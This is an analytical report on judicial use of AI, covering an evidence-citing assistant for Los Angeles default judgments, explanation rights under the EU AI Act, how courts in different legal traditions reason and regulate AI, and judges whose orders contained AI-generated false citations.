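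The researchers estimate that the attorneys have an average of four minutes per case, and a file runs to about 55 pages, which leaves four or five seconds per page. Nobody can compare account statements with a sworn declaration at that speed. In a sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court rejected none on the grounds covered by Worledge and colleagues' audit. (Elsewhere the paper gives the sample size as 96.) People made all these decisions, so having a human decide a case does not guarantee that anyone has really examined it.

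The researchers then built a tool, the Default Assistant, that finds its evidence before it writes anything. For each requirement, it searches the file for the most relevant pages, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, picks out quotations and tables from them. Ordinary software looks for each of these in the original documents, replaces it with text copied from the file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotations. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

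Working in this order should keep invented quotations out of the explanation. It doesn't prevent omissions, since the search returns only four or ten pages for each requirement. The system could also misread a genuine quotation, but a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that.

To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed twelve cases and had up to ten minutes per case. The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group, or 408 in total, although 66 students reviewing twelve cases each would have produced 792. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The table shows how often the decisions and the tool's own recommendations matched the majority view of the trained students.

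| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance proved | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration included | 97% | 99% | 98% |
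| Request no higher than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the tool improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, or 6%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%, about 13 seconds. It reduced errors by 47% on payment dates and by 62% on balances. For both, a reader has to search many pages for one fact, but can check it quickly once someone has found it.

The improvement on the most serious defects is less certain. In eleven reviews, the file contained a defect that should have ended the case. Students rejected the file in eight of these reviews without the tool and nine with it. The gain was clearer on inflated claims, where students caught 11 of 18 without the tool and 17 with it.

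The checklist both groups used may deserve some of the credit. The students working alone rejected most of the fatally flawed cases, far more than the court had, and their average times for the seven requirements add up to just under six minutes per case. The court might therefore benefit a good deal from using a checklist and spending two more minutes on each case. For 30,000 cases, the extra time would come to about 1,000 staff hours a year.

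Students with the tool still sometimes relied on it too much. They caught most of its mistakes, but for several requirements they accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students working alone got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct advice. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, which suggests that they were not just accepting its recommendations, although the differences are not statistically significant. On the seventh, they did slightly worse.

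The study doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. If the results with Theta carry over, a court might do better to show the quotation first and leave out the explanatory paragraph. The students used the tool for only one session and had more time than court staff have, so over-reliance could grow with months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

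### A payment date and a hospital stay

One of the tool's quotations reads, "The date of last payment on the credit account was on December 4, 2022." A reviewer can open the complaint, find the sentence and look for an account statement that supports it. If the statement shows the same date and the company sued within four years of it, the suit was filed on time.

Quotations are less useful when the answer is that something is missing. Fok and Weld point out that an answer to a maze is easy to check only if it shows a way out, because a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a quotation can prove that a file contains a sworn declaration, but not that it lacks one. A reviewer may have to go through all 55 pages to confirm a "Not Satisfied". She can at least ask the company to produce the document, so a mistaken "Not Satisfied" is easier to correct than a judgment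 against someone who never appeared.

In the case of the tenant who paid her rent late because she was in hospital, a tool could quote the hospital's letter, the lease and the passage in *Adeyemi* where the court called relief exceptional. The judge could verify every word and still not know whether to evict the tenant, because the quotations establish what happened and what an earlier court wrote, but not how much hardship should excuse. Psychologists whom Fok and Weld cite call such questions "judgmental", meaning that they have no demonstrably correct answer. For these, a tool can only offer arguments, and the judge has to test them as she would a lawyer's, by asking what they leave out and how the other side would reply. Accurate citations should not increase her trust in the conclusion.

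Even the payment date involves a legal choice, since someone has to decide what counts as proof. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of statements made outside court. The tool's instructions use the court's reading from September 2025. If the judges adopted the stricter reading and nobody updated the tool, its quotations would still be genuine, but they might no longer be enough proof. Worledge and colleagues made individual requirements easy to edit for this reason, but they admit that software can still make a court's practices harder to change.

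### What the losing party needs

A losing party needs an explanation to contest the decision, and in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) conclude that she should get one specific to her case. ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law and predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, comes only with a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by their legal merits and gives reasons for each result. A general description might help a party argue that the court should not use the tool, but she needs a specific explanation to argue that the tool got her case wrong.

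Scholars disagree about whether that explanation must also be faithful. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss a 2019 argument by Zerilli and colleagues that strictly requiring faithfulness would hold machines to a double standard, because judges don't disclose their true motives either, and parties contest the reasons in the judgment. The war crimes experiment supports the claim about judges, since those in the experiment never mentioned the defendant's character. But it also shows that with unfaithful reasons, a party can't answer an influence that nobody has disclosed. With software, the same hidden error may affect thousands of people. Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore want faithful explanations, even if courts sometimes have to use simpler and less accurate models to get them. They acknowledge that a strict requirement might rule out language models.

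That would be a large sacrifice, and it may be unnecessary where the judge has decided the case herself. If she reached her own view before opening the tool and wrote her own reasons, the party can contest those reasons. If she adopted an AI draft, the party needs to know much more about the draft. A court could meet much of that need by recording what the judge typed, which documents the system searched, which passages it retrieved and what answer it gave. Such a record would be accurate, although it wouldn't explain why the model relied on one passage rather than another. The woman with the credit card debt could see from it that the search never returned her bank statement.

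A losing party also needs to know every ground on which she lost. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still give no recourse, because more than one reason may be enough on its own to justify a refusal. Suppose a court refuses to set aside a default judgment against her because she applied late and because she showed no defence to the claim. If the explanation mentions only the delay, she may spend her appeal proving that she applied on time and still lose on the other ground.

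Most litigants and their lawyers could not audit a language model. Critics of explanation rights use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that people could. Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that courts must design explanations for real people, who differ in money, time and education. Another advantage of quotations is that someone with no technical knowledge can challenge them. A litigant can say that a payment listed on page 31 was not hers, but she would find little to argue with in a list of the factors that most influenced a model.

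### What Article 86 would add

European law already gives parties some of this. The European Convention on Human Rights requires reasoned judgments and lets each side see the material before the court, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law applying these duties to AI. The EU's data protection regulation gives a right to an explanation only for decisions made entirely by machine, so it would not cover a decision a judge makes with the help of an AI tool.

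Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would let a person affected by a decision obtain a meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) explains in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* that these include AI that helps judicial authorities establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case.

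In a case like the credit card one, the court would presumably have to disclose that a tool had checked the payment date and recommended judgment, and that the judge had agreed. The quoted words don't make clear whether the court would also have to hand over the prompt and the retrieved passages, or how faithful its explanation would have to be. According to the Act's introductory text, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The EU's highest court has held that the main purpose of the similar right under data protection law is to let people contest decisions. On that reading, a statement that "AI supported the review" would not be enough, because nobody could use it to contest the decision.

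A right like this would do little for most defendants in cases like those in Los Angeles. Someone who never answered the lawsuit is unlikely to ask how software checked it, and may first hear of the judgment when money is deducted from her wages. She depends on a person at the court opening the cited page before the judge signs.

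## How should explanations differ between legal systems and cultures?

The right to an explanation in Article 86 would apply across the European Union, where courts explain their decisions in very different ways. French judgments are traditionally short and German ones long, while Irish judges, like English ones, write at length about earlier cases. The differences are greater outside Europe. An explanation that lets a judge in one country check an AI's output may omit what a judge elsewhere needs, or rely on assumptions from the first country's law.

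### What counts as a good reason

In common-law countries such as England, a judge often follows the ratio of an earlier judgment because the facts are alike, or distinguishes the judgment because an important fact is different. An AI explanation for this judge should quote the passage that states the ratio and set out the facts of both cases.

A German judge usually starts from the text of a code. She divides the relevant provision into its elements, defines any that are unclear and checks whether the facts satisfy each one. If one element is missing, the claim fails. The most useful explanation for her would go through the elements in turn and give the evidence for each, much like the checklist for default judgments in Los Angeles.

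France and Germany both have civil codes, but their highest civil courts explain decisions differently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice discusses earlier decisions and scholars' opinions, often over many pages. France's Cour de cassation for a long time gave its reasons in a single sentence of clauses beginning "whereas", and did not cite its own precedents. Since 2019 it has written in numbered paragraphs and ordinary sentences, and in important cases it discusses its earlier decisions. A model that imitated the old French style would produce a deduction that didn't explain why the court read the code as it did.

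*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* draws the textbook contrast between common-law courts, which emphasise precedent and argument, and civil-law courts, which apply written codes. The distinction is less clear in practice, because French and German trial judges rarely ignore a settled line of decisions by higher courts, and English judges spend much of their time interpreting statutes.

China has codes too, but its Supreme People's Court also expects judges to decide similar cases alike. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes the software that supports this. Faxin 2.0, which the court launched in 2020, runs inside judges' case-management system. It shows a judge past decisions in similar cases and the usual range of damages or sentences. If her draft departs materially from the software's recommendation, the software issues a warning and records it under her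 account, and a senior judge may review the case. The parties receive the judgment and its reasons, but not the warning or the suggested range.

Faxin matches cases by recurring patterns, not by the legal reasoning that decided them. It can therefore treat two cases as similar because they share many features, even if the second lacks the feature that decided the first. The software is still useful because courts in China's poorer regions often lack judges with a formal legal education, and Faxin gives their judges the same reference points as judges in Shanghai.

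### Late rent in England, Germany and China

Comparative lawyers often ask how each legal system solves the same practical problem, a method they call functionalism. The tenant who paid her rent 24 days late because she was in hospital is a good example. Suppose she rents her home privately and pays monthly, and the landlord sues after she has paid, relying on the clause that lets him evict her after 14 days.

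In England, the clause would not be enough to evict her. Under the Housing Act 1988, as amended by the Renters' Rights Act 2025, a court can evict a private tenant like her only on a ground listed in the statute. One ground requires at least three months' unpaid rent, both when the landlord gives notice and at the hearing. Another requires some rent to be outstanding when he starts proceedings, and she has paid everything. A third covers tenants who persistently pay late, but she has paid late only once, and even a persistent late payer can be evicted only if the judge thinks it reasonable. An English judge would need the dates, the amounts and the current wording of each ground. Precedents would matter mainly for the meaning of "persistently" and for what is reasonable, so an AI tool should start with the statute, even though England is a common-law country.

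The German Civil Code also overrides the clause. A landlord can end a residential lease immediately for arrears only if the tenant falls behind by more than a month's rent over two successive due dates, or by two months' rent over a longer period. To end it with normal notice because of a breach, he has to show that the breach was her fault and more than trivial. An explanation for a German judge should therefore treat the hospital stay as a question of fault. Hardship is a separate question, which arises if the landlord has given valid notice and the tenant objects to it.

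In China, the clause matters more, because the Civil Code lets the parties agree in advance on events that allow one of them to end the contract. But in guidance from 2019, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to refuse termination if the breach was clearly minor and did not defeat the purpose of the contract. The judge would therefore have to explain why a delay of 24 days was or wasn't minor. If the landlord relied on the Code's ordinary rule instead, the judge would have to decide whether being in hospital was a good reason for paying late, and whether the landlord had first given the tenant a reasonable time to pay.

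A Chinese judge would also want to compare the tenant's case with the similar cases that Faxin found. Under guidance from 2020, if either party cites one of the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases", the court must state in its judgment whether it follows that case and why. It can respond less formally to other similar cases.

The tenant would probably keep her home in all three countries, so a tool that only predicted outcomes would look equally good in each. But a German judge could not use reasons written for an English court, nor could a Chinese judge use reasons written for a German one.

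### When state law isn't the only source

In some countries, a good explanation also has to draw on religious law. Pakistan's courts inherited much of their procedure from the British, but the constitution requires laws to conform to the injunctions of Islam, and a Federal Shariat Court can strike down many of those that don't. In murder cases, the victim's heirs can often forgive the killer or accept compensation. A judge explaining the sentence may therefore have to establish who the heirs are and whether they agreed freely, which an English judge would not have to do.

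Differences between legal systems also make bias harder to measure. In the JudgeGPT trial, researchers had a model score opinions for bias in favour of Islam. But a Pakistani judge who relies on an Islamic rule may only be applying the law, and a model would need to know Pakistani law well to distinguish that from bias.

Canada's Criminal Code requires judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". In *R. v. Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges must consider both the background factors that may have helped bring the offender to court, such as poverty or the break-up of a community, and the kinds of sanction that suit the offender's heritage. It added in *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012) that the offender does not have to prove that the background caused the crime. The rule is part of Canadian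 law rather than Indigenous law, although the sanction may reflect a community's own ideas about repairing harm.

Much of the information comes from a "Gladue report", whose writer often interviews the offender, relatives and members of the community. Some of the same facts, such as unemployment and a disrupted childhood, can raise a risk score and so support a longer sentence, while under *Gladue* they may be reasons for a shorter one. An AI summary that listed these facts under "risk factors" would be accurate but could mislead the judge into treating them as reasons for a longer sentence.

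The score may also be less accurate for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court found that the federal prison service had used risk tools on Indigenous prisoners for years without taking reasonable steps to check whether the tools were accurate for them. The case was about prisons rather than sentencing, but a judge could ask the same question about any score in the file.

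### Shared words, different meanings

Courts in many countries have adopted similar-sounding principles for AI. Lim and Akdemir argue that this agreement is partly an illusion, because courts in the United States, Britain and Australia use the words differently from Chinese courts. The table shows the differences Lim and Akdemir describe for "transparency", "bias", "reliability" and the idea of being heard.

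| Term | Common-law courts | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The output is right in this case, and the other side can test it | The system produces uniform, officially acceptable results across all cases |
| Bias | Unequal treatment that violates a person's rights | Unequal or inconsistent results that threaten social harmony |
| Transparency | The parties can find out how the court decided and challenge it | Supervisors can check whether judges followed the procedure and the recommendations |
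| Being heard | A party can influence the judge | A party can take part in a process that the state manages |

The Chinese column mostly describes how the state designed its systems. Lim and Akdemir concede that researchers know little about how closely judges follow the recommendations, and that some judges may adjust their drafts to satisfy the software while deciding as they please. There is plenty of evidence about practice in common-law systems, but it often doesn't fit the description in the common-law column.

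Common-law courts punish lawyers who cite invented cases, and the other side often exposes them, but sometimes only after a ruling. In Georgia, an appeal court had to overturn a divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on fake cases. In the default judgments in Los Angeles, there is usually no opponent to test anything. Common-law courts also sometimes settle for reliability in the Chinese sense. When Eric Loomis challenged a sentence influenced by COMPAS, a commercial risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted statistics about the score's overall accuracy, which don't show whether it was right for him.

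Transparency for the parties has limits too. COMPAS's developer kept its formula secret, and Loomis lost his appeal in 2016 without learning how the software had weighed the facts about him. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* describes a Kansas decision from the next year, *State v. Walls*, which held that a defendant must have access to the full risk assessment that the court had used to set the conditions of his probation. The two decisions are compatible, since a defendant might see everything the assessment recorded about him and still not know the formula.

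In England, judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). So an English litigant may learn no more about an AI search than a Chinese litigant learns about Faxin. The two countries still differ, because the English guidance doesn't provide for warning a senior judge when a colleague departs from the software's suggestion.

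The contrast over bias also needs qualifying. Several American courts continued to use COMPAS despite evidence that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, partly because judges kept their discretion over the sentence. Common-law systems also value uniformity. English judges must follow sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, and they must explain any such departure in open court. The defendant hears the explanation and can appeal, whereas Faxin's warning goes to the judge's superiors.

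Lim and Akdemir's argument about being heard is the most speculative. They say that if both sides use models trained on similar text, the two sides' arguments may become alike. Common-law courts should worry about this because they rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes. In China, the similarity is supposedly an advantage because it keeps both sides within officially approved interpretations. But this conclusion is based on how the systems are meant to work, not on a study of what Chinese defence lawyers argue. Lim and Akdemir also cite a Chinese article reporting that Shanghai's 206 System, which checks criminal evidence for gaps, cut average trial times by 20% to 30%. Shorter trials could mean that courts waste less time or that the defence says less.

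Comparing common-law courts with Chinese ones mixes a difference in legal tradition with a difference in political system. Lim and Akdemir reply that the two can't be separated, and that courts in France or Germany probably mean much the same by these words as common-law courts do. This is a fair defence if the aim is to show that global AI agreements can mislead, but it leaves open how much of the contrast is due to civil law. They suggest that civil-law judges are more willing to use AI because they direct the proceedings themselves, and mention ASSIS, a Brazilian system that drafts rulings with GPT-4 and imitates each judge's style. But the product being tested in Los Angeles does much the same for common-law judges.

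Both systems also endorse "human oversight", but they mean different things by it, and this is the most important contrast for a judge's moral agency. In common-law courts it means that the judge checks the software, whereas in China, according to Lim and Akdemir, it means that supervisors check judges who depart from the software. A Chinese judge could form her own view before opening Faxin and still receive a warning about her draft. Deciding first would protect her from anchoring, but not from worrying about her next performance review, which considers her reversal rate and her consistency with higher courts.

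### One country's law in another country's court

A judge can also receive foreign law without asking for it. The guidance for English judges warns that chatbots' "view" of the law often draws heavily on American and historic law. It also lists American spelling and US citations as signs that a lawyer or litigant has used AI.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested how language models' legal accuracy varies by place. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit and removed any clue to where they came from. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarise a relevant law. Two lawyers checked the summaries against the real provisions. The table shows the combined results.

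| Place | Any error | Major error | Any error on housing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

When the models made errors, they usually cited a real law but gave a section that didn't exist or summarised it wrongly. They almost never invented a whole law. All 32 answers that cited the tenancy statute of the Australian state of New South Wales contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models do worse on the law of small jurisdictions because less has been written about it online. California's law may also be easier for models because a few large codes contain most of it.

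Some of these errors were minor, such as a wrong subsection, and the rates are outdated because the models are from late 2024. The study also counted mistakes without tracing their causes. It shows that the models were more accurate on some places' laws than others, but it doesn't show that they replaced Australian law with American law.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined which country's institutions a chatbot assumes when the user doesn't name a country. It found that the guess depends on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A question in German, for example, might come from Vienna or Zurich, where the German Civil Code doesn't apply. A judge can avoid this mistake by naming her court in the prompt, but a litigant with no lawyer may not think of it.

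Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found far fewer errors when a model kept giving the same answer word for word. Differing answers would therefore be an easy warning sign for a judge in a small jurisdiction to check, although a model can also repeat a mistake.

Performance in smaller languages is probably worse, but Curran and colleagues tested only English. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of tests based on Taiwanese law, notes that legal tests from common-law countries mainly measure how well models compare cases, and that the results may not carry over to non-English-speaking jurisdictions. A high score on American bar exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a tool can apply a civil code written in Chinese.

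Training a national model is also difficult. Singapore's courts concluded that even 50 years of the country's case law was too little to train a good one, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts*. Smaller countries will mostly have to use foreign models and add their own law through retrieval, as Pakistan did with JudgeGPT. This gives the model the right statutes and precedents, but its interpretation of them still depends on assumptions it acquired in training.

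Those assumptions may include moral ones. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of how models rate images from different cultures, cites research showing that language models disproportionately reflect Western, English-language and American views. One of those studies, Ramezani and Xu (2023), compared models' moral judgements with answers to surveys on matters such as divorce and abortion from dozens of countries. It tested much older models than courts use now, and a bias in survey answers does not show that a model would decide a case differently. The risk is probably greatest with standards such as "reasonable care" or "good faith", where the text of the law does little to correct the model.

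### Local values and local injustice

If models carry foreign values, developers could adapt the models to local values. The objection is that local values can be unjust, and a model that absorbed unjust values would apply them more consistently than judges do.

A record of past decisions is a poor guide to a country's current values, because people within the country disagree about those values and change their minds. In Pakistan, for years, a man who killed his sister for "dishonouring" the family could escape punishment if her heirs, who were also his relatives, forgave him. Parliament changed the law in 2016, so that such a killer faces life imprisonment even if the heirs forgive him. A model trained mostly on older judgments might keep recommending the leniency that parliament had rejected.

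But refusing to adapt can be unjust. The Canadian Parliament changed its sentencing law because prisons held far too many Indigenous people, and *Gladue* requires judges to take account of a history that a uniform approach had ignored. Elected legislators chose this adaptation, and the offender can appeal if the judge fails to apply it. Faxin's users have less say, because officials choose which judgments go into the database and can leave out controversial ones.

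Lim and Akdemir propose that each system restate the other's concerns in its own terms. Chinese courts, for example, could treat unjustified discrimination as a danger to social order and suspend a tool that caused it. This might persuade officials, but it protects people only if mistreating them would cause unrest. A tenant with no supporters could be evicted without causing any. Their other, better suggestion for China is that courts give the parties a summary of the main factors behind a recommendation and let them object in writing before the judge decides.

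Lim and Akdemir's claim that procedural fairness "has no universal content" seems too strong, though they do not go so far as to call the two systems equally good. An explanation can be one page or eighty, open or end with the result, and rely on a precedent, a code or a religious text without wronging anyone. An impartial judge and a chance to answer the other side's case are much harder to give up. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and Britain, Germany, Canada and Pakistan have all ratified it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty alone won't settle the argument there.

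If a judge's career depends partly on matching the software's recommendations, her impartiality is at risk because she has a personal interest in one of the possible results, even if she has nothing against either party. The right to be heard requires more than being present in court. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* notes that, for the European Court of Human Rights, an accused person must be able to understand the proceedings and respond to them. A poor AI translation could prevent that even if every legal reason in the judgment was sound.

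One argument for the right to be heard doesn't depend on Western ideas about individual rights. A court that wants to treat similar cases alike has to know whether they are similar. The tenant may know something that sets her case apart from the ones the software matched with it, such as the date she went into hospital, but she can't point this out if nobody tells her which cases they were.

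## Where do courts and lawmakers draw the line, and who answers for mistakes?

Since 2023, courts have mostly written their own rules on using AI, and those rules determine whether anyone has to tell the tenant which cases the software matched with hers. Nearly all of them forbid judges to let AI decide a case and hold judges responsible for whatever they sign. They differ on which other tasks AI may help with, above all on whether it may help write the reasons for a decision.

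### The rules, task by task

Judges in England and Wales have two documents to follow. The guidance of October 2025 tells individual judges how to use AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools. On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of all four levels of court in Quebec signed common rules on judges' use of generative AI, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

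Colombia's rules come from judgment T-323 of 2024, in which the Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling that quoted ChatGPT. The US federal courts have had interim guidance since July 2025. South Africa has no guidelines yet. The closest is Judge Ingrid Opperman's separate opinion in the High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026), a dispute over private schooling. Her remarks on AI are not binding, and her two colleagues declined to discuss the subject.

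| Court | Search for law | Summarise | Draft | Assess evidence | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Only as a reminder of law the judge would recognise | Yes, with care | Not ruled out, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | AI can't replace reading the evidence | No |
| Quebec | Only inside documents the judge supplies | Only if strictly descriptive | Not the reasons or the result | No | No |
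| Colombia | Yes, if checked and disclosed | Yes, if checked and disclosed | Not in place of the judge's own reasoning | No | No |
| US federal courts | Yes, if verified, with extreme caution on new legal questions | Yes, if verified | Yes, if verified | No delegation of core judicial functions | No |
| South Africa (Opperman) | Yes, if verified | Yes, if verified | "Drafting support", if verified | Not addressed | No |

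The American entries in the table follow from a general permission to use AI and a general duty to verify its output. Robert Conrad, the head of the courts' administrative office, described both to the Senate in October 2025. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts don't fit the table because they mostly set out general principles, such as human oversight and the ability to audit a system.

Few of these rules have much force. Quebec's courts call theirs recommendations. New York's state courts have a stricter policy that all judges and staff must follow and that limits which tools they may use, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.

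The English position on legal research is less settled than the table suggests. The guidance advises judges against using AI to find law they can't verify independently. But Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants whose tasks will include legal research. The plan and the guidance may be compatible, since the guidance is mostly about public chatbots, and a tool linked to a maintained database could avoid the problems behind that advice.

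A research tool from the ministry raises a different problem, because the state prosecutes nearly every case in the Crown Court and a government department would supply the software that finds the law for the judge. The position statement partly addresses this. According to Legal Cheek, it makes a steering group the "sole route" for overseeing AI tools and pilots, with the lead judge for AI considering new products. South Africa's judges went further at their 2026 conference, resolving that the judiciary itself should keep ownership and governance of the AI systems it uses.

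### Should AI help to write the reasons?

Quebec's courts bar judges from using generative AI to analyse the facts, weigh the evidence, decide the outcome or write any part of the reasoning. Their reasons are that it "possesses neither judgment nor conscience", as translated in Narcity's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, and that nobody can hold it to account. The ban covers the effect of using AI as well as the purpose, so a judge who asked for a neutral summary would unintentionally break it if the summary settled her mind.

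Other courts accept AI assistance if the judge checks the result. Opperman looked at Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and listed drafting support among the uses that seem generally accepted there, provided the judge verifies the output and takes responsibility for it. In the Colombian case, a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge an autistic boy's family fees for his therapy. He asked ChatGPT about the law and put its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It also told judges to check what such tools produce and to disclose their use.

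The Colombian court cared about the order of events, while Quebec's courts would have objected to the text itself. They disagree about whether writing the reasons is part of deciding. Judges often say it is, because they sometimes find they can't justify on paper a result that seemed right after the hearing. A judge who has a language model write the reasons loses that warning, since the model can write a fluent justification for either side. If the judge in the tenant's case told a tool to draft reasons for eviction, she would get them and might never discover that she could not have written them herself.

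Defenders of AI drafting usually answer that clerks have drafted for judges for generations. Quebec's guidelines regulate only the use of AI tools, so they don't stop a judge from adopting reasons that a human clerk wrote. That looks inconsistent if writing is part of deciding. The best defence of treating the two differently is that a clerk, unlike a tool, may tell the judge that the argument doesn't work.

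Quebec's courts are cautious about AI partly for security reasons. English judges have a private AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their work devices, according to a notice in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Quebec's courts say they have no approved equivalent, although the Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives IA dans les tribunaux* (2026) records that the Superior Court began a chatbot pilot in autumn 2025. The courts therefore tell judges not to give AI any draft judgments, notes on pending cases or legally protected information, even to correct the grammar. A secure tool could remove that restriction, but the courts' objection that AI lacks a conscience would remain.

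Quebec's rule is harder to apply to summaries. The guidelines allow AI to be involved in "descriptive selection", which reports what someone said or wrote and in what order, but not in "normative selection", which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible. But any summary has to leave things out as less relevant. Both summaries of the eviction cases did so, even though they reported only what the judgments contain. A full chronology might satisfy the rule, but a short summary could only come close.

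The part of the guidelines closest to human-first assistance in the stricter sense is an optional checklist at the end. One question is whether the judge formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. If not, the checklist advises her not to use the tool. The courts stress that the checklist is not binding, and few judges would reach this question with a live case, because an earlier step rules out protected information and notes on pending cases. That step adds that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories.

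### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their intended use. A tool is high-risk if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to help courts research or apply the law. The Act doesn't ban such tools, but its introductory text requires that the final decision remain "a human-driven activity", and its articles place duties on both the provider and the court that uses the tool.

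Purely administrative tools fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act gives anonymising judgments as one example, and English judges already use AI for this. Sir Colin Birss explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) that the judge writes the judgment as usual, and the AI then suggests changes that she can accept or reject.

The Act also exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Polishing the prose of a finished judgment would presumably qualify, although Quebec's judges aren't allowed to use AI for it. Developers of software like China's Faxin might also claim the exemption by saying it only detects unusual decisions. But the exemption doesn't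 cover software meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, so much would depend on how people reviewed a decision after the software flagged it. Tools that profile people never qualify, so those that score the risk of reoffending remain high-risk.

A tool that summarises case law for judges is harder to classify. If a vendor sells it to courts for that purpose, it starts on the list because it helps them research the law. The vendor will probably argue that summarising is preparatory, like the indexing, searching and translation that the Act's introductory text mentions. But the exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". If the strict summary would lead the tenant's judge towards eviction and the lenient one away from it, the choice between them materially influences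 the outcome.

Lawyers could read the exemption in two ways. The first is that any tool that does a preparatory task is exempt, because lawmakers assumed that such tasks are harmless. The second is that the tool must also have no material influence on the outcome. The wording gives the first reading some support, since the exemption applies where "any" of the listed conditions is met. The second fits the purpose better, since a tool can influence a decision precisely because the judge uses it early. On the second reading, a search engine that returns a list of judgments would probably be exempt, while a tool that chooses the precedents and states the ratio of each would not. The vendor, which has an obvious reason to prefer the first reading, makes the initial assessment itself and has to document it.

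If a judge uses ChatGPT on her own initiative, the high-risk duties may not apply to OpenAI, because it didn't build the chatbot for courts. A court that adopted the same chatbot as its official research tool might take on the provider's duties, since it would have changed the system's purpose.

For high-risk tools, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The court must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so, and a court could give a well-trained judge full power to override the tool but only four minutes per file. The Act also doesn't require the judge to form a view before seeing the tool's output.

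These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the same classification, so a litigant whose judge used an exempt summariser would not have that right.

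### Rulings with false citations

Two American judges have most clearly admitted that AI errors reached their court orders. In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that weren't in them. He withdrew the opinion. In July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Lawyers for the state pointed out that his order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced the order and called the errors clerical.

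Neither judge mentioned AI until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask. Neals then explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. In both chambers, staff made the original error and the draft went out without the usual review. Both judges said they had tightened their procedures.

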